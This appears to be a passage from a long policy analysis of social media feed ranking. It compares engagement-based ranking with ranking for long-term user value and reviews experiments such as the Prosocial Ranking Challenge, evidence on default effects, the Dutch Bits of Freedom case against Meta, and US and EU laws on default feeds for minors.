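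The choice of survey question is more worrying. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked users whether the video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests. Neither answer helped predict who would come back the next day, whereas the question about returning raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. A company that chooses its survey by this test will drop the question about value and keep the one about coming back. Bakhshi and colleagues call the result "Long-Term User Value" in the paper's subtitle, but a person who can't stop watching gambling clips could truthfully answer "very likely". The researchers acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test do not establish longer-run value.

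Facebook's Reels feed of short videos uses the survey question "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the new model raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. Social Media Today cites Meta's figure that alignment with users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. Asking users is probably better than guessing from watch time, but it could still promote harmful videos, because a teenager with an eating disorder may find that extreme diet videos match her interests very well.

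### Losing engagement now and gaining it later

Platforms also score posts for quality, meaning a property that doesn't depend on the viewer, such as whether the post is clickbait. Pinterest has promoted this approach. Its "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals" combines surveys with independent assessments of quality, as Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* explains. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warns that careless ranking promotes the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today.

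Participants in the workshop generally believed that favouring quality raises long-term retention, even where it costs engagement at first. Experiments at YouTube and Facebook fit that belief:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity down after two years |
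| Facebook sent only notifications it judged relevant | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

Such reversals are exceptions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later workshop with people from 15 platforms, who largely agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. The participants suspected that publications exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Netflix checked 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same decision. But participants named content quality, the area that matters most here, as one of the few where reversals are more common. Two months would also have been too short to expose the decline at Facebook.

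A short test can miss most of an effect that builds slowly in one direction. Participants estimated that when a social media platform changes its ranking, half of the eventual effect on daily users appears in about a month. If half of the remainder appears each month after that, a two-week test detects only about 29% of the effect. Suppose a better feed immediately reduces activity by 0.5% because it drops some clickbait, while growing loyalty eventually adds 0.8% at this pace. The net effect would be −0.27% after two weeks, −0.1% after one month, +0.2% after three months and +0.3% after a year. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, so this change would probably never launch.

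*Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for it. If so, platforms ought to adopt better feeds without a law. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), published as *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, former Meta employee Ravi Iyer gave one reason why they may not. He said it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for an uncertain gain in two years.

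Retention doesn't prove that users value a feed, though, since the students who wished TikTok did not exist still went back to it. Where quality raises retention, a company has a commercial reason to provide it and mostly needs the patience to wait for the gain. A legal default matters more where a change would benefit users but not the company, and researchers cannot identify those cases with experiments that measure only activity.

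Changes to ranking rarely have much effect on measures of users' well-being. Cunningham and colleagues say the typical effect on such broad outcomes is below 0.05 SD after one to six months. Zuckerberg defended Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" as good for well-being, but when Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the switch, it found no difference between users who had the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. Narrower goals are more promising. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to raise general well-being.

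### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of alternative feeds is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), for which Stray, Baker and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, selected three and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to live feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election, whereas Milli and colleagues simulated their stated-preference timeline. The sample was 9,386 adults, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' ordinary ranking.

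| Feed | What it changed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
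| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets, matched to the user's topics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five feeds, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. The result was significant at the 5% level, which is modest evidence in a study with ten main outcomes. All five estimates pointed the same way, but they are not independent because they shared one control group.

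People spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, so the title of the team's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, holds only for X. The losses in time spent are small, but both they and the benefits could be larger on phones, where most people use social media and the extension did not work. The researchers also expect stronger effects if a whole platform switched, because creators would start writing for the new ranking.

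Users reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds, and their well-being did not change detectably. Four of the five feeds were designed to reduce polarisation, which is a goal for society, and nobody asked participants whether they wanted it. A feed can therefore improve on engagement ranking on polarisation without delivering long-term value to users. The feed that combined bridging with less toxicity did best, since it reduced polarisation without a significant loss in reported experience.

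### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Adding well-meant content without changing the ranking goal can go badly wrong. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a week-long campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave these clips a small ranking bonus for a random tenth of its users, until each user had been shown one clip. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others.

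Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. The effect on total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on how much those users liked them. The users' responses to the reminders supplied that data, and the system then recommended more of the entertainment that celebrity fans tend to watch. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in users' recommendations grew by 3.9% and that of anime by 2.5%, while the share of books shrank by 2.4%.

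Random assignment and the size of the sample make the increase convincing. The explanation is plausible but less certain. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in those eight weeks, far less than games. Staying up might also have caused part of the change in topics, if feeds contain more games at 3 a.m. than at noon. The effect is also surprisingly large for one clip of under thirty seconds. Only 18% of users in the campaign group received a reminder, so those who did would have had to nearly double their late-night use.

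A platform that counted views of the reminders would have called the campaign a success. Anything added to an engagement-ranked feed, including a wellness message, gives the engagement model more data. Judging the effect of such an addition requires tracking total use for months, including after the addition ends.

### Comparisons that last a year

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to make long-term comparisons a permanent practice. Each year, a platform would keep a random group of users on the current version of the app for at least twelve months, while everyone else received the updates. It would then publish how many people in each group still used the app daily, what they said about it in surveys, and measures of harm. Changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, could go to both groups.

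Comparing users kept on last year's feed with users on this year's would catch slow damage from the year's changes. But if both feeds rank by engagement and do the same harm, the two groups will look alike. To learn whether a feed built for long-term value is better, a platform has to give some users that feed and others the engagement-ranked one.

A holdout can also give misleading results if the platform stops retraining the models behind the frozen version, because that feed then gets worse and the new one looks good by comparison. The group therefore wants an independent auditor to examine both versions. The comparison must also be large. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, about the size of the drop in polarisation above, takes roughly 17,500 completed surveys for each version under the usual statistical standards. Meta could collect that many, but a small platform could not.

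### Who decides what counts as value?

Any company can say that it serves its users' long-term interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) deliberately keeps its definition of the concept generic so that each platform can find its own approach, but it requires evidence of desires that users have expressed and rejects "ambiguous behaviors". Yet *Better Feeds* lists daily use over time among the ways a platform might measure long-term value. Retention is one of the two main goals of TikTok's recommender, so TikTok could claim to comply already by that measure.

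Requiring surveys would tighten the definition, but companies write the surveys. People rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube has offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can also experiment until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That was arguably a good cause, but a company could use the same method to find a question whose answers track watch time. Outsiders have less room to cheat. They can file false reports to bury an opponent's posts, but they can't choose when a random survey appears. A regulator could write the question, but it would then be deciding what users ought to value.

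There is very little evidence on minors. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge recruited adults, and the platform results above are averages over all users. Moehring and colleagues suggest that platforms survey young people and follow guidance from public health authorities. The group's fallback for platforms that don't know enough about minors is an unpersonalised feed. Most platforms would probably have to use it today if someone else judged whether they knew enough, but it may never apply if they make that judgement themselves.

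### How a regulator could check

Publishing the weights would help less than it seems. Moehring and colleagues would have platforms reveal only which quarter of the range each weight falls into, to protect trade secrets. But a weight's effect depends on the probability the platform multiplies it by, as X's very large penalty for reports shows. In the bicycle example, a platform could give the survey term a weight of 0.1, truthfully announce that it ranks by what people find worthwhile, and still put the provocative post first. An auditor would learn more by rerunning the ranking without the survey term and counting how many of the top posts change.

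The targets a company sets for its ranking teams may be more revealing, because pay and promotion can depend on them. The group wants platforms to publish these targets as well. It admits that a company could publish one set and give its staff another, so an auditor would need access to internal records.

Regulators can also survey users without the company's help, as those in Britain and Australia already do. Moehring and colleagues recommend asking about regret. They cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. All five services personalise, so personalisation alone can't explain the difference. But users might regret TikTok because of its ranking, because of its endless scroll, or because all their friends are on it. A regulator can use regret surveys to decide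 which apps to investigate. To find out whether the feed is responsible, the regulator would have to put the same question to people randomly assigned to different feeds on one app.

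## Why regulate the default instead of offering a choice?

European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users, so people in the EU can already switch off personalisation on those platforms. But supporters of laws that set the default think nearly everyone will do nothing and keep the engagement-ranked feed.

### What defaults do elsewhere

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that switched from requiring employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan to enrolling new staff automatically and letting them opt out. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a review Madrian co-wrote, reports that participation rose from 37% to 86% among employees with 3 to 15 months'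 service. Nearly two-thirds of those enrolled automatically had kept both the contribution rate and the investments the company picked. Financial incentives had a much smaller effect at another employer with automatic enrolment, where participation fell by only 8 percentage points when the company stopped matching employees' contributions.

Defaults have an unusually strong effect on pension participation. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies of defaults, Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. By the usual conversion, that would have raised participation from 37% to about 67%. The results varied a lot, and in two of the studies people moved away from the default.

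People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. When two employers gave staff who had not joined the savings plan a form with one box to tick, participation among them rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months. People also put off changes they plan to make. In a 2001 survey at a large company, 68% of employees thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. A default can also look like advice from whoever set it, and the meta-analysis found larger effects where people saw the default as advice or as the status quo.

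Some of this inertia wears off. At several other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months but by 31 to 34 points after three years, as employees who were not enrolled automatically gradually signed up.

Users would probably be more likely to switch away from a mandated feed than employees are to leave a default pension plan. The employer wanted its staff to stay enrolled, but a platform that earns more from the ranked feed can invite users back to it every day and tell them that it did not choose the default. Users also see their feed far more often than employees see their pension, so they have more chances to notice that they dislike it.

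### How many people change their feed

Cunningham and colleagues' workshop found that at most a few per cent of users touch ranking controls. They also cite a 2022 estimate that 1% to 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed. Internal Meta documents from 2022 recorded that young users rarely change their settings, and that some found trying to change their notifications "overwhelming".

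Figures for the unprofiled feeds that EU law requires are harder to find. Moehring and colleagues report "little uptake" but give no percentage, and they cite the workshop's finding about controls in general. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to find out how often users switch to such feeds.

Better design can increase the use of controls. One platform at the workshop raised it as much as tenfold with techniques such as prompts and more visible buttons. X displayed the chronological feed in a tab beside the ranked one, and 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment were already using the chronological feed, though the share among all users may have been lower.

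The most useful evidence comes from a different setting. A 2021 Meta document, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, compared what happened when people had to ask for hidden like counts with what happened when hiding them was the default. The same arithmetic works for the pension plan, if the people under each default were otherwise similar:

| | Joining the pension plan | Hiding like counts |
|---|---|---|
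| Choose it when they have to ask | 37% | 0.72% |
| Keep it when it is the default | 86% | 35% |
| Reject it when it is the default | 14% | 65% |
| Go along with either default | 49% | about 34% |

Hidden like counts became almost 50 times as common when they were the default, so the 0.72% opt-in rate was a very poor measure of how many people would accept them. But nearly two-thirds of users turned like counts back on. If users responded the same way to a mandated default feed, about a third would keep it and most of the others would switch back with a few taps.

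### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok announced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, switched on by default. Teenagers who reach the limit can enter a passcode to continue, which TikTok says requires "an active decision" (Michigan Public, 2023).

TikTok's 60-minute daily limit barely reduced the time teenagers spent on the app. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), an article on internal documents from state investigations, TikTok's tests found that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. The documents also show that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

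By contrast, adults in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set their own limits in advance and mostly could not override them, and these limits cut use by 16%. TikTok's prompt appears in the middle of a session, when the teenager most wants to continue. The two groups differed in age and in other ways, but the most likely reason for much of the gap is that TikTok's limit is easy to dismiss. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young Peoples Mental Health* (2025) similarly criticises such limits for leaving children and parents to resist a design built to maximise engagement.

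A law that required only "a default limit of one hour" would have allowed TikTok's version. To make much difference, the law would also have to specify what a user must do to get past the limit and how soon a change to the limit takes effect.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

An opt-out can also fail because the platform keeps undoing it. Until January 2026, Dutch users who chose an unprofiled feed on Facebook or Instagram got the profiled one back when they reopened the app, and sometimes when they moved to another section. The unprofiled feed also had drawbacks unrelated to ranking. Instagram hid it behind a logo, and users who chose it lost direct access to their messages, according to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group.

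In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, the campaign network EDRi (2025) and other groups complained that people could not make Meta's unprofiled feed their default. They complained to Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta's European subsidiary. In September Bits of Freedom also sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a procedure for urgent cases because a parliamentary election was due on 29 October.

On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice of a feed not based on profiling when they switch sections or close the app. Meta also had to make that choice easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's Android home page and in both apps' Reels sections. If Meta did not comply within two weeks, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

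The court reasoned that users choose the unprofiled feed deliberately, and that they do not decide to reverse that choice by moving around the app. Having to repeat the choice causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that the court therefore treated resetting the choice as a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that EU law prohibits. The court also linked control over the feed to the freedom to gather information, which matters particularly before an election.

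Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until the end of the year because a rushed fix carried greater risks. The old design was therefore still in place when the Dutch voted. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original order, although roughly 4% of users did not get them until mid-March.

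On appeal, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The judges upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It also failed to persuade the judges that the small arrow leading to Instagram's other feeds was too obscure. By May, Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review how the lower courts applied the law but not the facts.

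The order covers only the Netherlands, and Meta says the issue belongs to European regulators rather than national courts. EDRi (2026) has accused YouTube, too, of making its unprofiled option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. But a lasting choice is feasible. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from a Finnish public fund, gives LinkedIn full marks for letting users switch temporarily or permanently.

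The Dutch courts left the profiled feed as the default, so new users still get it unless they change the setting. The case supports a proper right to opt out, but it does not show whether many people would use one.

### People may like the feed they have

Some dissatisfied users leave a platform instead of looking for a setting, so low uptake of an alternative feed doesn't necessarily mean that people are content. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users shape their recommendations, 12 participants said they had stopped using a platform or moved to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. Interviewees were also less likely to open the page for followed accounts, for the sensible reason that the ranked feed already included those accounts' posts.

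Polls suggest much more demand for change than the use of settings does. In a 2024 YouGov survey for a group of campaign organisations, 61% of EU citizens wanted recommender systems based on behavioural profiling turned off on social media (People vs Big Tech, *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off*). The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed* adds that 55% were uncomfortable with profiling as the default. The gap between the 61% and the few per cent who use the settings could be due to inertia. It could equally be because people can easily object to "behavioural profiling" in a survey without having to live with the feed that replaces it.

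Moehring and colleagues acknowledge that users switch away from chronological feeds when they can, and regard this as a reason not to mandate them. A dull default would let platforms claim that the public prefers engagement ranking, when users had only shown that they prefer it to one poor alternative. This is a good argument for a better default, but it gives little support to the laws that require an unpersonalised one.

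Users' contentment with the current feed is also weaker evidence than it seems. If most people keep whatever feed they are given, the engagement-ranked feed is popular partly because the platform made it the default.

### Parents and false birthdays

Moehring and colleagues want a better default for minors because a choice alone may not protect them enough at their stage of development. Rules that require parental consent go further by giving the decision to someone who doesn't use the feed. A parent may well judge a 12-year-old's interests better than the child can, but this argument is much weaker for a 17-year-old. Parents are also subject to inertia, so a low consent rate might mean that they disapproved of personalised feeds, had never opened the request, or had children who never asked.

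If a platform relies on stated age, a default for minors also misses those who registered as adults. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had done so. Stricter rules could make this worse, because teenagers have more reason to lie about their age if they need a parent's permission to change the feed than if they can change it themselves. Age checks might reduce the problem, and a default for users of all ages would avoid it.

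### Telling inertia from preference

In the pension research, one employer's default contribution was 3% of pay, and 28% of staff with 15 to 24 months' service contributed 3%. After the employer raised the default to 6%, only 4% of comparable staff contributed 3%. Roughly six in seven of the 28% therefore seem to have contributed 3% because it was the default. If they had all wanted that rate, about 28% of the comparable staff should have moved down to it.

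A platform could test whether people prefer the ranked feed or just stay with the default by randomly starting new users on one feed or the other. Both feeds would need to have the same features and be one tap away, and the platform would need to save every choice. Preference would explain the ranked feed's popularity if about the same share of each group ended up on it, while inertia would explain it if most people stayed where they started. The X experiment can't be used to tell which is right because the researchers paid participants to stay on the feed they were assigned.

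Platforms could also test removing the default and requiring users to choose a feed. One employer required new staff to decide by a deadline whether to save, then switched to letting them sign up whenever they liked. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under the deadline, and without it, participation took two and a half years to reach the same level. If a compulsory choice between feeds, repeated once people had tried both, moved as many users as a mandated default, the mandate would be hard to justify.

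When people choose a feed also matters. Some might return to the ranked feed at midnight but pick the chronological one when asked to choose for the next day. Their return would then look like the self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues measured. If users chose the ranked feed for the next day too, there would be good reason to think they prefer it.

Meta could use data it already holds to compare how many Dutch and Belgian users chose the unprofiled feed before and after January 2026, when it stopped resetting the choice in the Dutch version only. A jump in the Netherlands alone would show that the resets had been keeping people off that feed. If nothing changed, users might prefer the profiled feed or might stay on it out of inertia, because it is the default in both countries.

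## Which laws set the default, and on what evidence?

The strictest rules on default feeds come from US states and protect only children. They apply to feeds that use personal data, whatever those feeds are optimised for. European Union law also covers adults, but as the Dutch case showed, it entitles them to an alternative feed without changing the default. American legislators have justified their rules mainly with research on how much time young people spend on social media, and hardly any of that research compares different ways of ranking posts.

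### Parental consent in California

California's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act* (SB 976), enacted in September 2024, prohibits a platform from giving an "addictive feed" to anyone it knows to be under 18 unless a parent consents. The term covers any feed of users' posts that the platform selects or orders using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The Act exempts search results, private messages, and posts by creators the viewer has expressly asked to see.

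The definition does not mention clicks, watch time or any other ranking goal. On a plain reading, it sorts feeds like this:

| Feed | Optimised for | Can a minor have it without a parent's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The country's most-liked posts | Engagement | Yes |
| Newest posts from accounts the child follows | Nothing | Yes, if videos do not start automatically |
| Posts on topics the child ticked in a list | Stated preference | Apparently not |
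| Posts this child would probably call worth their time, judging by past behaviour | Long-term user value | No |
| Posts this child will probably like or keep watching | Engagement | No |

A topic the child ticks is "information provided by the user", and the exception for requests covers only specific items and creators. A platform therefore seems to need a parent's permission to use a child's own statement that she likes football. The fourth feed is close to the default that Moehring and colleagues propose for American minors, so a platform that adopted their proposal in California would need parental consent for every child.

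SB 976 also limits time on the addictive feed to one hour a day unless a parent changes the setting. A known minor gets that feed only with a parent's consent, so the limit restricts children whose parents have already agreed to the feed. A child without consent could spend five hours on a chronological feed and never reach the limit. Parents who consent to the personalised feed can still require the app to open on an unpersonalised one.

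Until the end of 2026, the feed rule applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it will apply unless the platform has reasonably determined that the user is an adult. The state must issue rules on age checks and parental consent by the same date. The California Department of Justice's progress page on those rules, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), shows that the department was still reviewing public comments in November. Another state office then has 30 working days to check the rules, so a version submitted in December might not clear until late January. The companies have also sued, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to suspend the feed provisions in its August *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

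The legislature's findings are almost entirely about social media use. The legislature cites the Surgeon General's statistic that three hours a day doubles the risk of poor mental health, along with links to low self-esteem, disordered eating and worse sleep. It also says that social media is more strongly associated with depressive symptoms than television or electronic games are. In one finding, it calls "the algorithmic delivery of content" an addictive feature that poses a significant risk of harm, but it cites no study for this.

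*SB 976 (Skinner)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Jonathan Haidt on the rise in depression and suicide during the 2010s, Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, and a magazine article on how TikTok's algorithm holds attention. It also states that the bill would require chronological feeds by default, which is wrong because a platform could comply with a list of the most-liked posts.

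Better evidence was available, but the law's findings do not mention it. A year before California passed the law, Guess and colleagues had published their experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, which directly tested the kind of feed the law would make the default. The participants were all adults, so the experiment did not show how children would respond.

### California's ban for under-16s

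Governor Gavin Newsom signed *AB 1709* (California Legislature, 2026) on 10 September 2026. The law bans platforms from giving children under 16 a personalised feed or autoplay, even if a parent agrees, so for this age group it sets a ban rather than a default. Parental consent will still be enough for 16- and 17-year-olds. Penalties are up to $25,000 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $50,000 for knowing ones. The law takes effect in January 2027 unless a court stops it. Meta, TikTok and Google are challenging it (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

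The bill started out as a ban on accounts, but the final version lets under-16s keep an account as long as it has no addictive features. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped to change the bill, welcomed the decision to regulate design features rather than stop young people from joining. Legislators did not fully revise the bill's findings, which still call a minimum age for social media use "reasonable and evidence-based", although the law no longer sets one.

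The findings also fit the duty poorly because they class infinite scroll and notifications as addictive, while the final law bans only personalised feeds and autoplay. An earlier version of the bill covered infinite scroll and notifications, and the attorney general can add other features by regulation. Until that happens, a platform could give a 12-year-old an endless chronological feed, with notifications all day, and still comply with AB 1709.

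AB 1709 comes closer than SB 976 to naming the ranking goal. It describes addictive features as ones "intended to maximize engagement" and lists the personalised feed among them. A platform might argue that a feed built for long-term value is not intended to maximise engagement, so the ban does not cover it. The state could reply that the legislature had already decided that every personalised feed qualifies. The wording supports either reading, and the one that prevails will determine whether platforms can legally offer under-16s in California a personalised feed built for long-term value.

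Supporters relied heavily on the companies' own documents. Jim Steyer, the head of a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the companies had engineered their products to hook children and that "their own researchers proved it worked" (Common Sense Media (2026)). These documents are more relevant to ranking than surveys of screen time, because some discuss recommendations. They are good evidence of what the companies wanted and believed, but the findings do not use them to separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications or infinite scroll.

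The rest of the findings concern social media use. One refers to brain-imaging research that linked habitual checking to greater sensitivity to social rewards. This is probably a 2023 study that followed 169 American schoolchildren for three years, and its researchers cautioned that they could not tell whether checking had caused the difference. Evidence about checking also seems to support restricting notifications more than changing the order of posts.

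The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an analysis of the earlier version of the bill, quotes another committee's view that algorithmic feeds are the "biggest and most central" of the harmful features. The quoted passage cites an article in a psychology magazine and a newspaper report on lawsuits by states as evidence against these features in general. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave legislators stronger evidence, a study in which increases in preteens' social media use predicted later symptoms of depression. The study helps to establish which came first, but it concerns social media use rather than algorithmic feeds in particular.

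### New York's three-step argument

New York passed its law a few months before SB 976, and California copied much of it. The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) requires platforms to get a parent's consent before they give anyone under 18 a personalised feed or send them notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. The act has no default time limit.

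The state attorney general issued the final rules on 28 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 25 January 2027. According to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026), platforms will have to check the age of users who claim to be over 17, for example with an identity document, a video, or a cross-check of their email address and phone number. The act bars the attorney general from suing until 180 days after it takes effect, so the first case could not come before late July 2027.

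The rules also settle which apps the law covers. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, an app is covered if its active users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds over any six-month period. If an app's users spend 50 minutes a day on private messages and 10 minutes on a personalised feed, the feed's share is 17% and the app is exempt. Another five minutes on the feed would raise the share to 23%, and the law would apply. This is a sensible way to exempt messaging apps, but a teenager who spends hours on an exempt app's feed gets no protection.

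New York's case for the law is clearer than California's. Legislators argued that personalised feeds make young people spend more time on social media, that more time is linked to depression, anxiety and self-harm, and that children have too little impulse control to stop. The first claim is about ranking, and the feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and the Indian app support it reasonably well, though none focused on children. New York's statement of intent cites no study of feeds.

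The evidence linking time spent on social media to mental illness is weaker. The statement describes social media as "ten times more dangerous" than other screen time, without naming the research. It adds that for girls, poor mental health is more strongly associated with social media use than with binge drinking, obesity or hard drug use. This comparison apparently comes from the 2022 reanalysis by Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues.

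The comparison with hard drugs is misleading, because a correlation depends on how common a behaviour is as well as on how much harm it does. If 1% of girls took a drug that lowered their well-being by one standard deviation, the correlation between taking the drug and well-being would be about −0.10. If half of all girls used social media heavily, and this lowered their well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, the correlation would be about −0.15. Social media would have the stronger correlation even though the drug did more than three times as much harm to each girl who took it.

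Techdirt's *As Yet Another ‘Protect The Kids’ Bill Is Declared Unconstitutional* says the premise that algorithmic feeds are inherently bad is false and has no support. This goes too far, given what the feed experiments and test-account audits found. But the criticism does apply to the statement of intent, because no study has measured the "dramatic negative effect" on children that the statement attributes to these feeds.

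New York legislators have also proposed a law for adults. The New York State Senate's *Enacts the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for all act* (2025), which was in committee in January 2026, would give every user a switch to turn off personalised recommendations without changing the default. In *Sen. Gounardes, AMs Bores & Rozic Announce New Social Media Safety Legislation*, Gounardes (2025) supports the bill with the three-hour statistic, a link between social media use and depression in adults, and a survey in which 40% of people aged 18 to 22 said they felt addicted. This evidence is again about use, but an off switch needs less justification than a default because it changes nothing for people who ignore it.

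None of these American laws and bills makes long-term value or users' stated preferences the ranking goal.

### Default time limits

In August 2026, Meta agreed to limit minors' hours of use, a week into a trial in which states accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 would by default have a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. If other platforms accepted similar terms, the limit would fall to one hour and the block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

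The proposed settlement, which needs court approval, is much less strict about ranking. Teenagers could choose an unpersonalised feed, but the ranked one would remain the default. *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta now argues its two-hour limit is better than California's ban on personalised feeds. Meta has an obvious interest in keeping its ranking, but the limit follows more directly from the research that legislators cite. It would also be much harder for a teenager to bypass than TikTok's passcode.

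A Virginia statute sets a similar default, limiting children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changes the limit. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has challenged it in court. Unlike California's one-hour limit, Virginia's covers the whole app, whether or not its feed is personalised. The statute contains no findings about harm.

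### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Its rules on recommender systems mostly concern information, choice and risk:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain the main factors in the ranking, and make any choice between feeds easy to find |
| 28 | The same platforms, if children can use them | Take proportionate measures for children's privacy, safety and security |
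| 34 and 35 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks, including those from recommender systems |
| 38 | The same large platforms | Offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling |

None of these articles sets a default feed, so a platform can start every user on a feed based on profiling. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, cite no studies when they warn that recommender systems can amplify some messages and that interface design may encourage addictive behaviour.

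Moehring and colleagues think regulators could use the existing law to set a default. In their guide for European policymakers, they suggest building on Article 27 by optimising every user's default feed for long-term value. They also suggest that the feed without profiling under Article 38 need not be chronological. A platform could survey a sample of users, work out which posts people in general find worthwhile, and show those posts to everyone. Such a feed would use no data about the individual and would reward frequent posters less than a newest-first feed does. But it could serve people with unusual tastes badly, and nobody has tested it.

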